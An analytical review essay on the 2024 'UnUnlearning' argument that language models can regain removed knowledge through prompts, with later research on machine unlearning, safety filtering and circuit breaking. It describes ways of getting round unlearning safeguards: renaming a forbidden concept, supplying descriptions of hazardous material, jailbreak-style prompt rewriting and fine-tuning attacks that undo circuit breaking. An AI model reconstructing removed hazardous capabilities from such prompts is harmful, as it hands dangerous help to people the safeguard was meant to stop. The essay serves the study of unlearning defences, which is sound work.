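# The "UnUnlearning" argument: can a language model be given back knowledge it was made to forget?

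## What the 2024 paper argues

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, some particular knowledge. Researchers developed it mainly to let people withdraw their personal data from models that had already learned from them. In the 2020s, AI developers also began using it to keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from helping with dangerous or unlawful tasks. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind dispute this second use. They argue that a user can put the missing knowledge, or a description that leads to it, back into the model through the prompt, which they call "ununlearning". They conclude that even after a perfect deletion, developers will have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, though they have doubts about filtering too.

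### From deleting data to preventing conduct

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, a little at a time, with each adjustment building on the ones before. The model doesn't store its training data in separate rows as a database would. Deleting a record from the training set afterwards doesn't change the parameters, and nobody can identify which ones the record affected.

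In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, named the reversal of such effects "machine unlearning". Privacy came first among their reasons, but they had others, so the usual account that unlearning began purely as a privacy tool is a little too simple. A malware detector, for example, has to forget any bad examples that an attacker has slipped into its training data. Cao and Yang also described a lab colleague who kept receiving news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* after lending a friend his laptop.

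Privacy law set the direction of the research that followed. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this "right to be forgotten" to cover models trained on the data as well, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still disputed. The obvious way to comply is to discard the model and train a new one without the person's data. For many standard kinds of model, this is also the only way to remove the data completely, according to *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019).

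*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) judges unlearning by comparing it with retraining without the deleted record. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many different models, some more likely than others. The paper therefore defines unlearning as successful when training with a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it. Methods that meet this standard are called exact. The paper's own method splits the training data into separate portions, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Deleting a record then requires retraining one small model instead of one large one. This was 4.63 times as fast as starting over on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where it also considerably reduced accuracy.

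Even such shortcuts require too much computation for today's language models, as *FIT to Forget* (2026) notes. Most work instead concerns approximate unlearning, which uses less computation to alter the existing model so that it imitates a retrained one, with no guarantee of success. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Meta's model Llama 2. Training the model had taken more than 184,000 hours of computation on graphics processors, and altering it took about one. Afterwards it described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". Answers like this cannot show that the unlearning was exact. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the exact standard concerns the whole distribution of models, and agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish it.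 The model may still reveal the knowledge in response to a question that nobody tried.

Meanwhile, the aim of unlearning had widened from deleting particular records to removing capabilities, a request that Shumailov and colleagues phrase as "I do not want my model to be able to perform X". In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, together with an unlearning method that lowers a model's score on them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts, or "jailbreaks", that get round the refusals. Unlearning was attractive because even a successful jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. Li and colleagues presented it as one part of a larger defence.

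The 2024 paper's objection to unlearning rests on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use facts or carry out tasks that appear only in its prompt. A model given an invented word and its meaning can use the word correctly a line later, without any change to its parameters. Unlearning works on the parameters, so it doesn't prevent a prompt from supplying the removed knowledge again.

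### The definitions and the formula

Shumailov and colleagues offer seven definitions, all of which they label informal. They define knowledge as any information available to the model, whether in its parameters, in the prompt, or in an outside source it can retrieve from. This broad definition already supports part of the argument, because if anything in the prompt counts as the model's knowledge, no change to the parameters can guarantee that the model lacks a given piece of it.

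The paper then divides unlearning by purpose. Unlearning for privacy removes what the model learned from an identified part of the training data, the "forget set", and succeeds to the extent that the result matches a model retrained without that set. Unlearning for content regulation removes any knowledge the developer believes is behind impermissible outputs, regardless of which documents it came from. Ununlearning is the process by which a model gains, through in-context learning, knowledge that it has lost or never had. Because this includes knowledge the model never had, a developer who leaves the dangerous documents out before training faces the same difficulty as one who removes their effects later.

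The formal statement of the claim is one line long:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

- M is the original model.
- X is everything that can go into the model, training data and users' later inputs alike, and X̂ is the part of X that the developer has declared impermissible.
- M̂ is the model after unlearning. The paper writes u(M, X̂) = M̂, where u is the unlearning method: it takes the original model and the impermissible material and returns the altered model.
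- "prompt" is a context that an adversary writes, and the plus sign joins it to the input.
- ≈ means that the outputs on the two sides are about the same.

Given the right context, the altered model responds to the forbidden material much as the original model did without any context.

The formula leaves unclear how strong the claim is, because it gives no measure of "about the same" and no limit on what the prompt may contain. If the prompt contains the forbidden answers, the relation holds for any model that can copy text from its prompt, so we learn very little about unlearning from it. The relation becomes interesting when the prompt contains less than the answers and the model has to supply the rest. The formula also uses X̂ for both the material to remove and the input on which to compare the two models. That is harmless in a sketch, but anyone testing the claim would have to separate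 the two uses.

### The tiger and the zebra

The paper's main illustration is a toy world with six basic facts, or "axioms": ears, eyes, tail, big, striped, gallops. Out of these the authors build three "theorems". Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Something that is big, is striped and gallops is a zebra. Spelled out in basic facts, the three animals look like this:

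| | Ears | Eyes | Tail | Big | Striped | Gallops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Tiger | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Zebra | | | | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly from the model. A user writes that a "velk" is a big, striped cat and asks whether velks have tails. The model still has the concept "cat", and cats have tails, so it answers that they do. It can go on answering questions about velks, and every answer is about tigers, even though the word "tiger" never comes up.

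The developer might delete "striped" as well. That would break the definition of a velk, but it would also reduce the zebra to a big thing that gallops, and nobody wanted to remove knowledge of zebras. Deleting "big" would damage the zebra too. Deleting ears, eyes or tail would leave the zebra intact but damage the cat. Deleting the concept "cat" but keeping its parts would achieve little, because the user could still define a velk as something big and striped with ears, eyes and a tail. The developer is stuck because every basic fact the table lists for the tiger is also true of some other animal.

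That feature of the example deserves more attention than the paper gives it. If tigers in the example had a roar that no other animal shared, the developer could have deleted the roar without removing anything about cats or zebras, and a user who wanted it back would have had to describe it from scratch. The argument is therefore strongest when the forbidden thing is a new combination of ordinary parts. The paper's chemistry example is of this kind. A developer removes every use of the word "bomb", a user describes a bomb under another name, and the model answers from the general chemistry it has kept for legitimate purposes.

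Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with removing training data. To stop an image model from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could remove from the training data everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue. This might well work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody had asked to remove. A narrower deletion would remove less unrelated material but leave more of the parts from which a model can rebuild the character.

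### Why exact unlearning fails too

Shumailov and colleagues argue that better unlearning methods would not solve the problem, because it remains even with exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one never trained on the forget set. In the toy world, that model has trained on nothing about tigers, but it has learned about cats, stripes and zebras, which is enough for it to reason from the definition of a velk. The model can therefore still reason about tigers, even though the developer removed the tiger data perfectly.

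The argument seems right so far. The authors then reason that no method can remove knowledge better than never having trained on it, so if ununlearning is a problem under exact unlearning, imperfect unlearning can only make it worse.

This argument is partly sound. An imperfect method may leave traces of the forbidden knowledge in the parameters, and the model can then draw on those traces as well as on general knowledge when prompted. But the step from "imperfect" to "worse" relies on a standard from privacy, where success is defined as matching a model retrained without the forget set. In content regulation, the developer wants a model that cannot do X, and retraining is not necessarily the best way to get one. Another method could, in principle, leave a model worse at handling tigers than one that had never encountered them, so that it makes mistakes even when the prompt describes the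 animal in full. Such a method would fail to imitate retraining, but it would serve the developer's purpose better.

The possibility is plausible. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) describes how existing unlearning methods impair a model's use of removed knowledge even when the prompt explicitly provides it, and treats this as an unwanted side effect. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), with which Shumailov and colleagues align their idea of unlearning for content regulation, had already rejected retraining as the standard for unlearning, though for a different reason. When engineers have found only some of the manipulated examples in a training set, retraining on the remaining data teaches the model the undiscovered ones again.

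Shumailov and colleagues observe that a model that never saw a tiger counts as perfect unlearning under the classic definitions but still fails to serve the developer's purpose. They call for a way to limit a model's reasoning regardless of what the prompt contains. Their "only worse" claim applies to methods that try to imitate retraining and fall short, but not to every method that changes a model's parameters.

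### Supplied and derived knowledge

The definition of ununlearning covers two different cases. A user may paste the forbidden knowledge into the prompt in full, or may give only a description from which the model derives the rest using what it still knows. The velk example is of the second kind. The paper moves between the two cases without noting the difference. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* comes close to distinguishing them. It describes the ununlearning argument as one about cues and descriptions that let a model recover what it had lost, and treats knowledge that the prompt explicitly provides as a separate question.

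The difference matters because some facts, once removed, cannot be derived. Suppose a developer removes every document containing a certain person's phone number. No description of the person, however detailed, will lead to the digits, because nothing about the person determines them. Bogen and colleagues rightly point out that a model familiar with phone numbers in general might still produce this one. But ten digits allow ten billion combinations, and even if an area code narrows the field, the model has no basis for selecting the right number over the others, so the number can return as knowledge only if somebody supplies it.

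Much of what people want removed is arbitrary in this way. Eldan and Russinovich discussed an example in their work on Harry Potter, some months before the DeepMind paper. They noted that making the model treat the name "Harry" as if it were "Jon" would not count as forgetting, since a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back. This is a simple form of the renaming trick. They thought the model had to lose the link between Harry Potter and magic, or Hogwarts. The trick stops working once that link is gone, because a novelist chose the link and a model cannot work it out from general knowledge of boys and boarding schools.

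What a user gains depends on how the model gets the knowledge back. Someone who pastes in a phone number learns nothing when the model repeats it. Supplied knowledge can still be useful, since a model may explain or apply a long technical document that the user could not follow alone. The paper's definition of knowledge also includes material that a model retrieves for itself, which the user may never have seen. Derivation is more worrying because it can give users conclusions they did not have. This is hard to see in the toy example, since anyone who can define a tiger as a big, striped cat already knows nearly everything the toy model could add. The risk is serious when the description is easy to give and its consequences are hard to work out.

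The paper does not estimate how many real hazards are like that. It concedes that some tasks "are not perfectly solvable from descriptions alone", and its conclusion covers only models with strong in-context learning. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the model and on what was removed. A model that reasons poorly may fail to work out the forbidden result from the description, while a stronger model with the same gaps in its training would succeed.

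### Scope and standing

Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments, so the ≈ in their formula is a conjecture, which others later tested. The paper seems to have remained a preprint. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists it only as a preprint, and ML Anthology's *Shumailov, Ilia*, a list of 20 conference, journal and workshop papers that runs into 2026, does not include it.

"UnUnlearning" explicitly excludes privacy from its argument, with good reason. A person who asks a company to delete her data wants the model to stop using it. If a stranger later types her address into a prompt, that may be a separate wrong, but it does not undo the deletion.

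Copyright is harder to classify. The abstract lists "unlicensed copyrighted" material among the things a model should not possess, along with inaccurate and malicious information. But a request to remove a novel concerns particular documents, much as a privacy request does, and a novel's sentences are about as arbitrary as the digits of a phone number, so a user who wants a chapter back has to paste it in. A character's appearance is different, because a prompt can describe a red and blue suit with a web pattern and an image model can draw it. The derivation argument therefore applies to the character's appearance but not to the book's text, although the abstract puts both in the same category.

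## How other researchers have received the argument

### Privacy and copyright

Bogen and colleagues adopt the word "ununlearning", quote its definition, and apply the argument to privacy, which Shumailov and colleagues had left out. Their paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and has more than thirty authors from computer science, law and policy. Five of them (Shumailov, Hayes, Triantafillou, Papernot and Jagielski) also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which had nine authors, so the later paper develops the argument but does not give it independent support.

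In their example, a developer deletes a person's data and retrains the model from scratch without it, but the training data still includes many people who resemble him. A user then types in a few facts about him, perhaps public ones such as his age and address, and asks about his health. The model combines these facts with what it learned from the similar people, and its answer reveals something sensitive.

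A person's health is easier to predict than a phone number, since age and neighbourhood shift the odds of many illnesses. But a description of a man doesn't establish what illnesses he has in the way that knowing a velk is a cat establishes that it has a tail, so the model's answer is an informed guess. Bogen and colleagues note that even a wrong guess can violate the man's privacy, which seems right. Still, the model could have made the same guess if his records had never been in the training data, so it has not regained anything that the deletion removed.

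Whether unlearning has failed here depends on its goal. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both often called unlearning. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the model's parameters. Suppression means that the model, or the system around it, becomes less likely to produce certain outputs. In the man's case, retraining achieved removal but did not guarantee suppression.

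Privacy law sometimes requires suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in the relevant countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. California's privacy regulators count an inference about a consumer as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile. Extending the argument to privacy is therefore sound when the concern is what a model outputs, but the original reason for excluding deletion requests still holds when the person asked only for removal.

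Bogen and colleagues add a copyright example involving a real model, the image generator CommonCanvas. Its training images all carry Creative Commons licences, so they include no unlicensed Disney pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include people's own photographs of the character, like the ones visitors take at Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", the model produces an image that a court could find "substantially similar" to the protected character.

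The case is good evidence that a developer can leave out a whole class of copyrighted works and still get a model that draws the character. It is weaker evidence for ununlearning, because the prompt contained only the character's name. The knowledge was already in the model's parameters, and a developer who had also removed the holiday photographs might well have eliminated it. Ununlearning would require a user to describe the mouse to a model trained without pictures of him. Removing more data also has a drawback specific to copyright, because the law permits some copying and a model that cannot draw a character cannot draw a parody of him.

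### Rebuilding from what remains

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), none of whom worked on the 2024 paper, provide more independent support in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. If a developer removes a particular chemical synthesis or security exploit, the model may rebuild it from harmless material it has kept. An exploit, for instance, may need only the right combination of basic programming concepts.

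The difficulty is partly one of logic. Suppose that a model holds two facts, A and B, which together imply C, and that the developer wants C gone. Deleting C alone achieves little, because the model can work it out again. That leaves three options:

- The developer can delete A or B as well, and lose something that other users need.
- The developer can disable the model's ability to draw inferences, which would make it nearly useless.
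- The developer can try to block this one inference and leave all the others working.

Ununlearning makes the first option even harder. In the velk example, A is the fact that cats have tails, B is the statement that a velk is a big, striped cat, and C is the conclusion that velks have tails. Because the user supplies B in the prompt, deleting B from the parameters is pointless, and the developer would have to delete what the model knows about cats instead.

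Shumailov and colleagues hoped for the third option when they called for limits on reasoning that hold whatever the prompt contains. It may be hard to achieve, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "combine facts freely, except for these two" is an awkward rule. Training may produce a shallow block that a rephrased question gets past, or it may damage reasoning more widely. This tendency doesn't prove that the option can't work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had some success with circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, though not against attackers who could retrain the model.

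None of this applies to a fact that can't be inferred from other facts. A deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data, so Barez and colleagues call privacy the "most viable application" of unlearning. Their paper and the one by Bogen and colleagues mostly discuss different things, though they may seem to disagree, because a developer can delete a patient's record and still have a model that guesses at the patient's illness.

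Barez and colleagues also suggest that removing knowledge could make matters worse. A model that has lost one route to a dangerous substance might find another that uses different materials and is harder to detect. A model that knows nothing about security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. The second worry seems more solid because it follows directly from the loss of knowledge, while the first needs experimental evidence, which they don't report.

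### Supplied knowledge and leftover knowledge

Barez and colleagues do cite the 2024 paper, but for a different claim. In a passage on testing, they list it with two other works as having shown that prompts can be effective at "extracting unlearned knowledge from LLMs". Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had not shown this, and they had not argued it either. Extraction recovers knowledge that stayed in the parameters because the unlearning was incomplete. In ununlearning, the user supplies the knowledge, or enough for the model to derive it, and this can work even if the model's parameters never held it.

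Leftover knowledge and supplied knowledge have different remedies. A better unlearning method would leave less knowledge behind, and exact unlearning would leave none of what the model learned only from the forget set. Neither helps when the knowledge is supplied to the model afterwards. A developer who confuses the two problems might pay to retrain a model from scratch and expect that to solve both. A critic might wrongly treat every successful attack on an unlearned model as confirmation of the 2024 argument.

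Other papers are similarly loose in citing the work. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how unlearning methods fail across different kinds of task, then cites the 2024 paper as questioning whether such methods are fit for use. The 2024 paper does question that, but on other grounds. Ye and colleagues' own results concern knowledge left over after unlearning. They trained a model to decline questions about famous people, which cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on ordinary questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer but doesn't mark it, so the model had evidently kept much of the knowledge.

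Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, cite the 2024 paper to support the point that it is hard to judge whether unlearning has succeeded. They also hold that if any method can recover information, the model had only suppressed it. The velk is a counterexample, because a model that never trained on tigers has no tiger knowledge to suppress.

In practice, Diamant and colleagues are more careful than their principle requires. They tried an automated attack called PAIR, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly until it works, but dropped it because its prompts often leaked clues or partial answers to the test questions. They were right to do so, because a model could use those hints to answer correctly even if it had no leftover knowledge.

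Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, correctly summarise the argument that introducing related knowledge in the prompt can make a model behave as if it knew what it had forgotten. However, they list it beside studies that recover knowledge left in the model after unlearning, and their own experiment is a clear example of such recovery. They took questions that a model had stopped answering correctly after unlearning and added a short instruction to focus on certain words already in the question, such as "Northern". On average across six unlearning methods, this recovered 31% of the lost answers about the Harry Potter books, 51% of those about news stories and 54% of those on the WMDP test of hazardous biology. The instruction contained no new facts, so the answers must have come from the model's parameters, apart from some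 lucky guesses on the multiple-choice WMDP questions.

When a prompt contains new facts, a researcher can test whether an unlearned model's correct answer came from the prompt or from leftover knowledge by giving the same prompt to a model that never trained on the forget set. If that model also answers correctly, the prompt supplied the answer or enough to derive it. If only the unlearned model does, some of the knowledge was left over. The comparison requires training a second model from scratch, which takes a lot of compute, but O'Brien and colleagues have released models trained with and without documents on dangerous biology, and suggest using these models to study unlearning. They also accurately cite the 2024 paper for the point that a language model need not know harmful information to provide it.

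The looser reading also appears in legal scholarship. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad write that recent empirical research shows adversaries inferring or reconstructing "forgotten" personal data. They cite the 2024 paper, among other works, to support this, although it is neither empirical nor about personal data. Their recommendation that regulators treat unlearning as a partial remedy alongside others does not depend on the citation.

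### Does the user gain anything?

A more direct challenge is that if the user has to supply the dangerous knowledge, it is unclear what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues raise a version of this in a footnote about models with search tools. The user could search for the same harmful information without the model, so the model is likely to offer only limited help. The point seems even stronger for pasted text, which the user already has, but its strength depends a good deal on how much the user supplies.

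When the user supplies all the information, the objection is correct for a phone number but not for a technical document that the user cannot follow alone. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and is stuck on parts of it. The model explains the difficult steps, using general chemistry that the developer had good reason to keep. How much this helps depends on how much of the recipe the user already understood, and for some users the explanation may be most of what they needed.

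A user who supplies only a description gains more, because the model works out the rest, as in the bomb example. Bogen and colleagues add the case of a user who lacks a "missing piece", a single chemical reaction that is harmless by itself but completes what the user already knows. Diamant and colleagues simulate a similar user in their tests by putting questions and answers on the hazardous subject in the prompt before a new question. The objection fails in these cases, provided that the model can do the derivation.

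A defender of unlearning could reply that a model usually cannot be given back what it was made to forget, because much of the difficulty in making a weapon may lie in experimental details that nobody can deduce from a description. That is plausible for laboratory work but less so for software, where an attack may follow from the code and from general principles that any programming assistant has to know.

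In the last case, the user supplies nothing. If the model also has no search tool, ununlearning cannot occur, and the model can help only if it kept some of the knowledge or can rebuild it unaided. Unlearning is most useful here, and governments worry about this kind of user. An American executive order, since rescinded, singled out models that lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer who stops a model from helping people who know nothing about the subject has achieved something, even if better-informed people can still get help from it.

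When the model has a search tool, the footnote's point applies directly, because anyone can open the same pages. The best reply is that a novice may not know what to search for, which results to trust or how to combine several papers into a procedure, and a model may be able to do all of that. Bogen and colleagues also mention the search-engine comparison but leave the question open. Settling it would probably require an experiment comparing what novices achieve with a model and with a search engine.

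### When bringing knowledge back is legitimate

In many cases it is hard to see ununlearning as a failure at all, though the little-gain objection accepts that it is one and disputes only how bad it is. Suppose a company deletes a patient's records from its training data at her request, and she later pastes in a letter from her hospital and asks what it means. The model is then using facts that the company removed, but nothing has gone wrong, because she chose to share them for this purpose. Bogen and colleagues make the related point that inferences may be acceptable if the training data and the prompt data were both processed with proper consent.

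Copyrighted material offers similar cases. A reader may paste a page of a novel into a prompt to criticise or parody it, and American law often allows this as fair use. Bogen and colleagues also think a court would be unlikely to hold someone liable for generating a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeping it private. So bringing copyrighted material back through a prompt is not by itself an infringement.

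Shumailov and colleagues can accept the point about personal data, which they had excluded anyway. The point about copyright is harder for them to accept because they did include it. Their best reply is that permission covers a particular person and purpose, and the model's parameters provide no way to check either one. The hospital letter might belong to somebody else, or a user might describe a character in order to sell the resulting pictures. These are real wrongs, but they come from what someone does with the material, and deleting it from the training data could not have prevented them. The objection therefore largely succeeds for copyright, because whether a developer has failed depends on how the knowledge is used, and its return alone isn't enough to show failure.

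O'Brien and colleagues extend the same thought to dangerous knowledge. In another footnote they suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could leave such knowledge out of training and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This arrangement would rely on in-context learning, the ability that Shumailov and colleagues see as the problem. A user without access to the database could get around the restriction by finding the same documents elsewhere and pasting them in. The arrangement also offers no protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and connect to their own database.

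## What experiments show about returning removed knowledge

The most direct test of the ununlearning claim uses models that never learned the material, which is the state that perfect unlearning would produce.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from the full training set. For the others, they first removed documents on "dual-use" biology, which serves ordinary research but could also help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. That surely removed plenty of harmless text, but it also made the unwanted knowledge less likely to slip through. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions without answer options,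 they scored no better than chance.

The researchers tested whether these models could use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. They collected 1,000 abstracts of biology papers on the filtered subjects and had another language model write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a layperson would find hard without it but trivial with it. Each model took the test "closed-book" and then "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the model trained on the unfiltered data.

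The 2024 formula holds here, at least for supplied knowledge. But this is the easy case, because the abstract contains the answer and the model only has to find it. By design, a layperson could find it too, so the objection that the user gains little applies in full.

Another of their tests comes closer to checking whether a model can derive the removed knowledge. The researchers put 16 questions and answers on the same subject into the prompt, then asked a different question. The filtered models mostly still did poorly, especially without answer options. The examples didn't contain the new answer, and the models evidently couldn't infer it from them. This is unsurprising for questions like these. One asks which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and a model can't work that out by reading about other viruses. A stronger model might have done more with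 the same examples, since these models were weak even for their size.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which does affect what a model can do with its prompt. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text processed so far. Circuit breaking adds small sets of new parameters at several layers and trains them to keep the activations for harmless text unchanged, but to turn those for text about the forbidden topic at right angles to their old direction, so that later layers can no longer extract the information they used to.

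Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions, even though the prompt contained the answer. This is because circuit breaking scrambles how the model processes any text on the topic, including text in the prompt.

No model withstood an attack that combined further training with the open-book prompt. Circuit breaking on its own also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its needs. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. Circuit breaking therefore looks more useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private than to one that releases them.

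### When unlearning blocks the prompt as well

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* reports a similar comparison for approximate unlearning. The researchers used two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, that had been trained on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors who could not have appeared in earlier training data. They applied six unlearning methods to remove 5% of this material, then asked the models about the removed authors, with and without the answer in the prompt. Another language model graded the replies from 0 to 1.

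When the prompt contained the answer, scores on Gemma fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the method. On Qwen, five methods lowered scores by between 13.4% and 100%, and the sixth did little harm. One prompt stated that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but an unlearned model replied that she grew up in Tokyo.

The most extreme results came from RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with their WMDP questions. Like circuit breaking, it interferes with activations, but it does so by pushing them towards random values. With the answer in the prompt, Gemma scored 0.00 after RMU and Qwen scored 0.05, and the models often produced strings of meaningless syllables. But on other subjects they did about as well as models unlearned by other methods.

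The paper attributes this damage to how the methods train the model. Most of them penalise the model for producing the removed answers and reward it for keeping others. Neither part of the training includes prompts that contain the removed fact, so the penalty also affects how the model answers those prompts.

The proposed repair adds a third term to the training objective. The altered model and a frozen copy of the original both process a prompt that contains the removed fact and a question about it. The new term penalises the altered model for differences between the two models' probabilities for each next word. The altered model thus learns to answer from the prompt as the original would, while the older penalty still suppresses answers from memory.

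The researchers added this term to three of the methods. Average scores with the answer in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. Scores without the answer changed by only two or three percentage points. For RMU on Gemma, the score with the answer rose from 0.00 to 0.99, and the score without it rose from 0.00 to 0.01.

What a model can recall is therefore separate from what it can use, and a developer can change one while barely changing the other. This supports the main claim of the 2024 paper, because the repaired RMU model recalls almost nothing but answers almost perfectly when a prompt supplies the fact. But it counts against the paper's further claim that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. The filtered biology models showed that a model can still use facts from its prompt after perfect removal, whereas unrepaired RMU, which is far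 from perfect removal, left a model unable to repeat a fact from its prompt.

So far, this method offers little to a developer who wants to block a whole field of knowledge. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the removed facts were about invented people, unrelated to anything else a model needs to know. Blocking chemistry in the same way would run into the zebra problem, because other users would need much of the scrambled material. The test prompts also used the authors' names, and a user could get round the block by renaming the author, as in the velk example. Finally, the block makes no exception for people who are entitled to ask about their own documents.

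*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence that unlearning can stop a prompt from restoring removed knowledge, although its result looks stronger. After 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code, the model Yi-6B's accuracy on this material fell from 78.90% to zero. Including five examples of the material in the prompt raised it only to 0.01%.

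However, the model had collapsed. Xu and colleagues class this outcome as "catastrophic", meaning performance also fell on material the model was supposed to keep. At the nearest lower training setting they report for the same method, accuracy on that retained material dropped from 65.5% to 6.2%, and at the nearest higher setting it dropped to zero. The score on a school mathematics test dropped to zero at both. A model in that state can hardly use any prompt, so its failure with this prompt is little evidence about removed knowledge in particular. Brief further training on the removed material brought accuracy back to 78.21%. Even training on unrelated text brought it to 65.66%, which means much of the underlying ability had survived in the parameters.

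### Facts that follow from other facts

The closest research on derived knowledge concerns "deep unlearning", which *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduces with a family example. A developer removes from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. If stepchildren are ruled out, the removed fact follows from the other two.

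They define success in terms of everything that follows from what is left. A method has deeply unlearned a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

K is the set of facts the model held at the start, U is the set the method removed, and R is a set of rules such as the one about husbands and fathers. Ω is the set of facts that remain, plus any that the rules can produce from them.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They trained four models on the facts and used four unlearning methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. For each target fact, they worked out sets of facts whose removal would block every way of deducing it, with no unnecessary facts included. A set could contain more than ten facts. They measured how much of a blocking set each method removed and how many of the other facts survived.

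No method reached 80% on both measures. When a method deleted a fact properly, by removing at least 80% of its blocking set, on average no more than 77% of the other facts survived. The methods damaged other family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs, which illustrates the zebra problem, since family relationships were the facts closest to the target.

The experiment used a computer program to apply the rules, without asking the models to reason. It therefore measures what someone could deduce from the remaining facts rather than what the model does deduce. A small model may well hold both facts about Xavier Ross and never combine them.

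The same caution applies to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which used 200 real facts from a database built largely on Wikipedia instead of invented families. After unlearning, the researchers collected the related facts that the model still confidently affirmed. A separate language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly these facts implied the removed one. Counting the related facts lowered measured forgetting by at least 20% in most cases.

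Some of the inferences are also less certain than those about family relationships. In one example, a model had lost the fact that an architecture firm designed a building in Toronto, but it retained the facts that the firm is known for its link with a property company and that the company owns the building. These facts make the removed one a good guess but don't prove it, since the company could have bought a building that another firm designed.

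Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested whether more selective deletion would do less damage, using larger models and relationships from the Harry Potter books. If a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it can still infer this from knowing that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The researchers searched each model for chains of facts leading to 100 such targets. They then compared removing only the target, removing every fact in the chains as well, and removing just enough facts to break each chain. For the last option, they chose the facts that the model held with the least confidence overall, because they expected these to be the smallest loss.

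The table gives the results for gradient ascent, a simple method that reverses ordinary training on the facts to be removed. Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.900 for Qwen and 0.814 for Gemma.

| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
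| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and selected facts | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and selected facts | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

The perfect forgetting score on Gemma means very little, because the scoring counts a chain as broken when the model gives a wrong answer about any fact in it. A model that can no longer answer questions therefore gets a perfect score. The results of the selective version are more encouraging. They suggest that in a larger web of facts than the tiger example, cutting some links does less harm than cutting others. But the gains shrank as the number of targets grew. With the selective version on Qwen, the average forgetting score across five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

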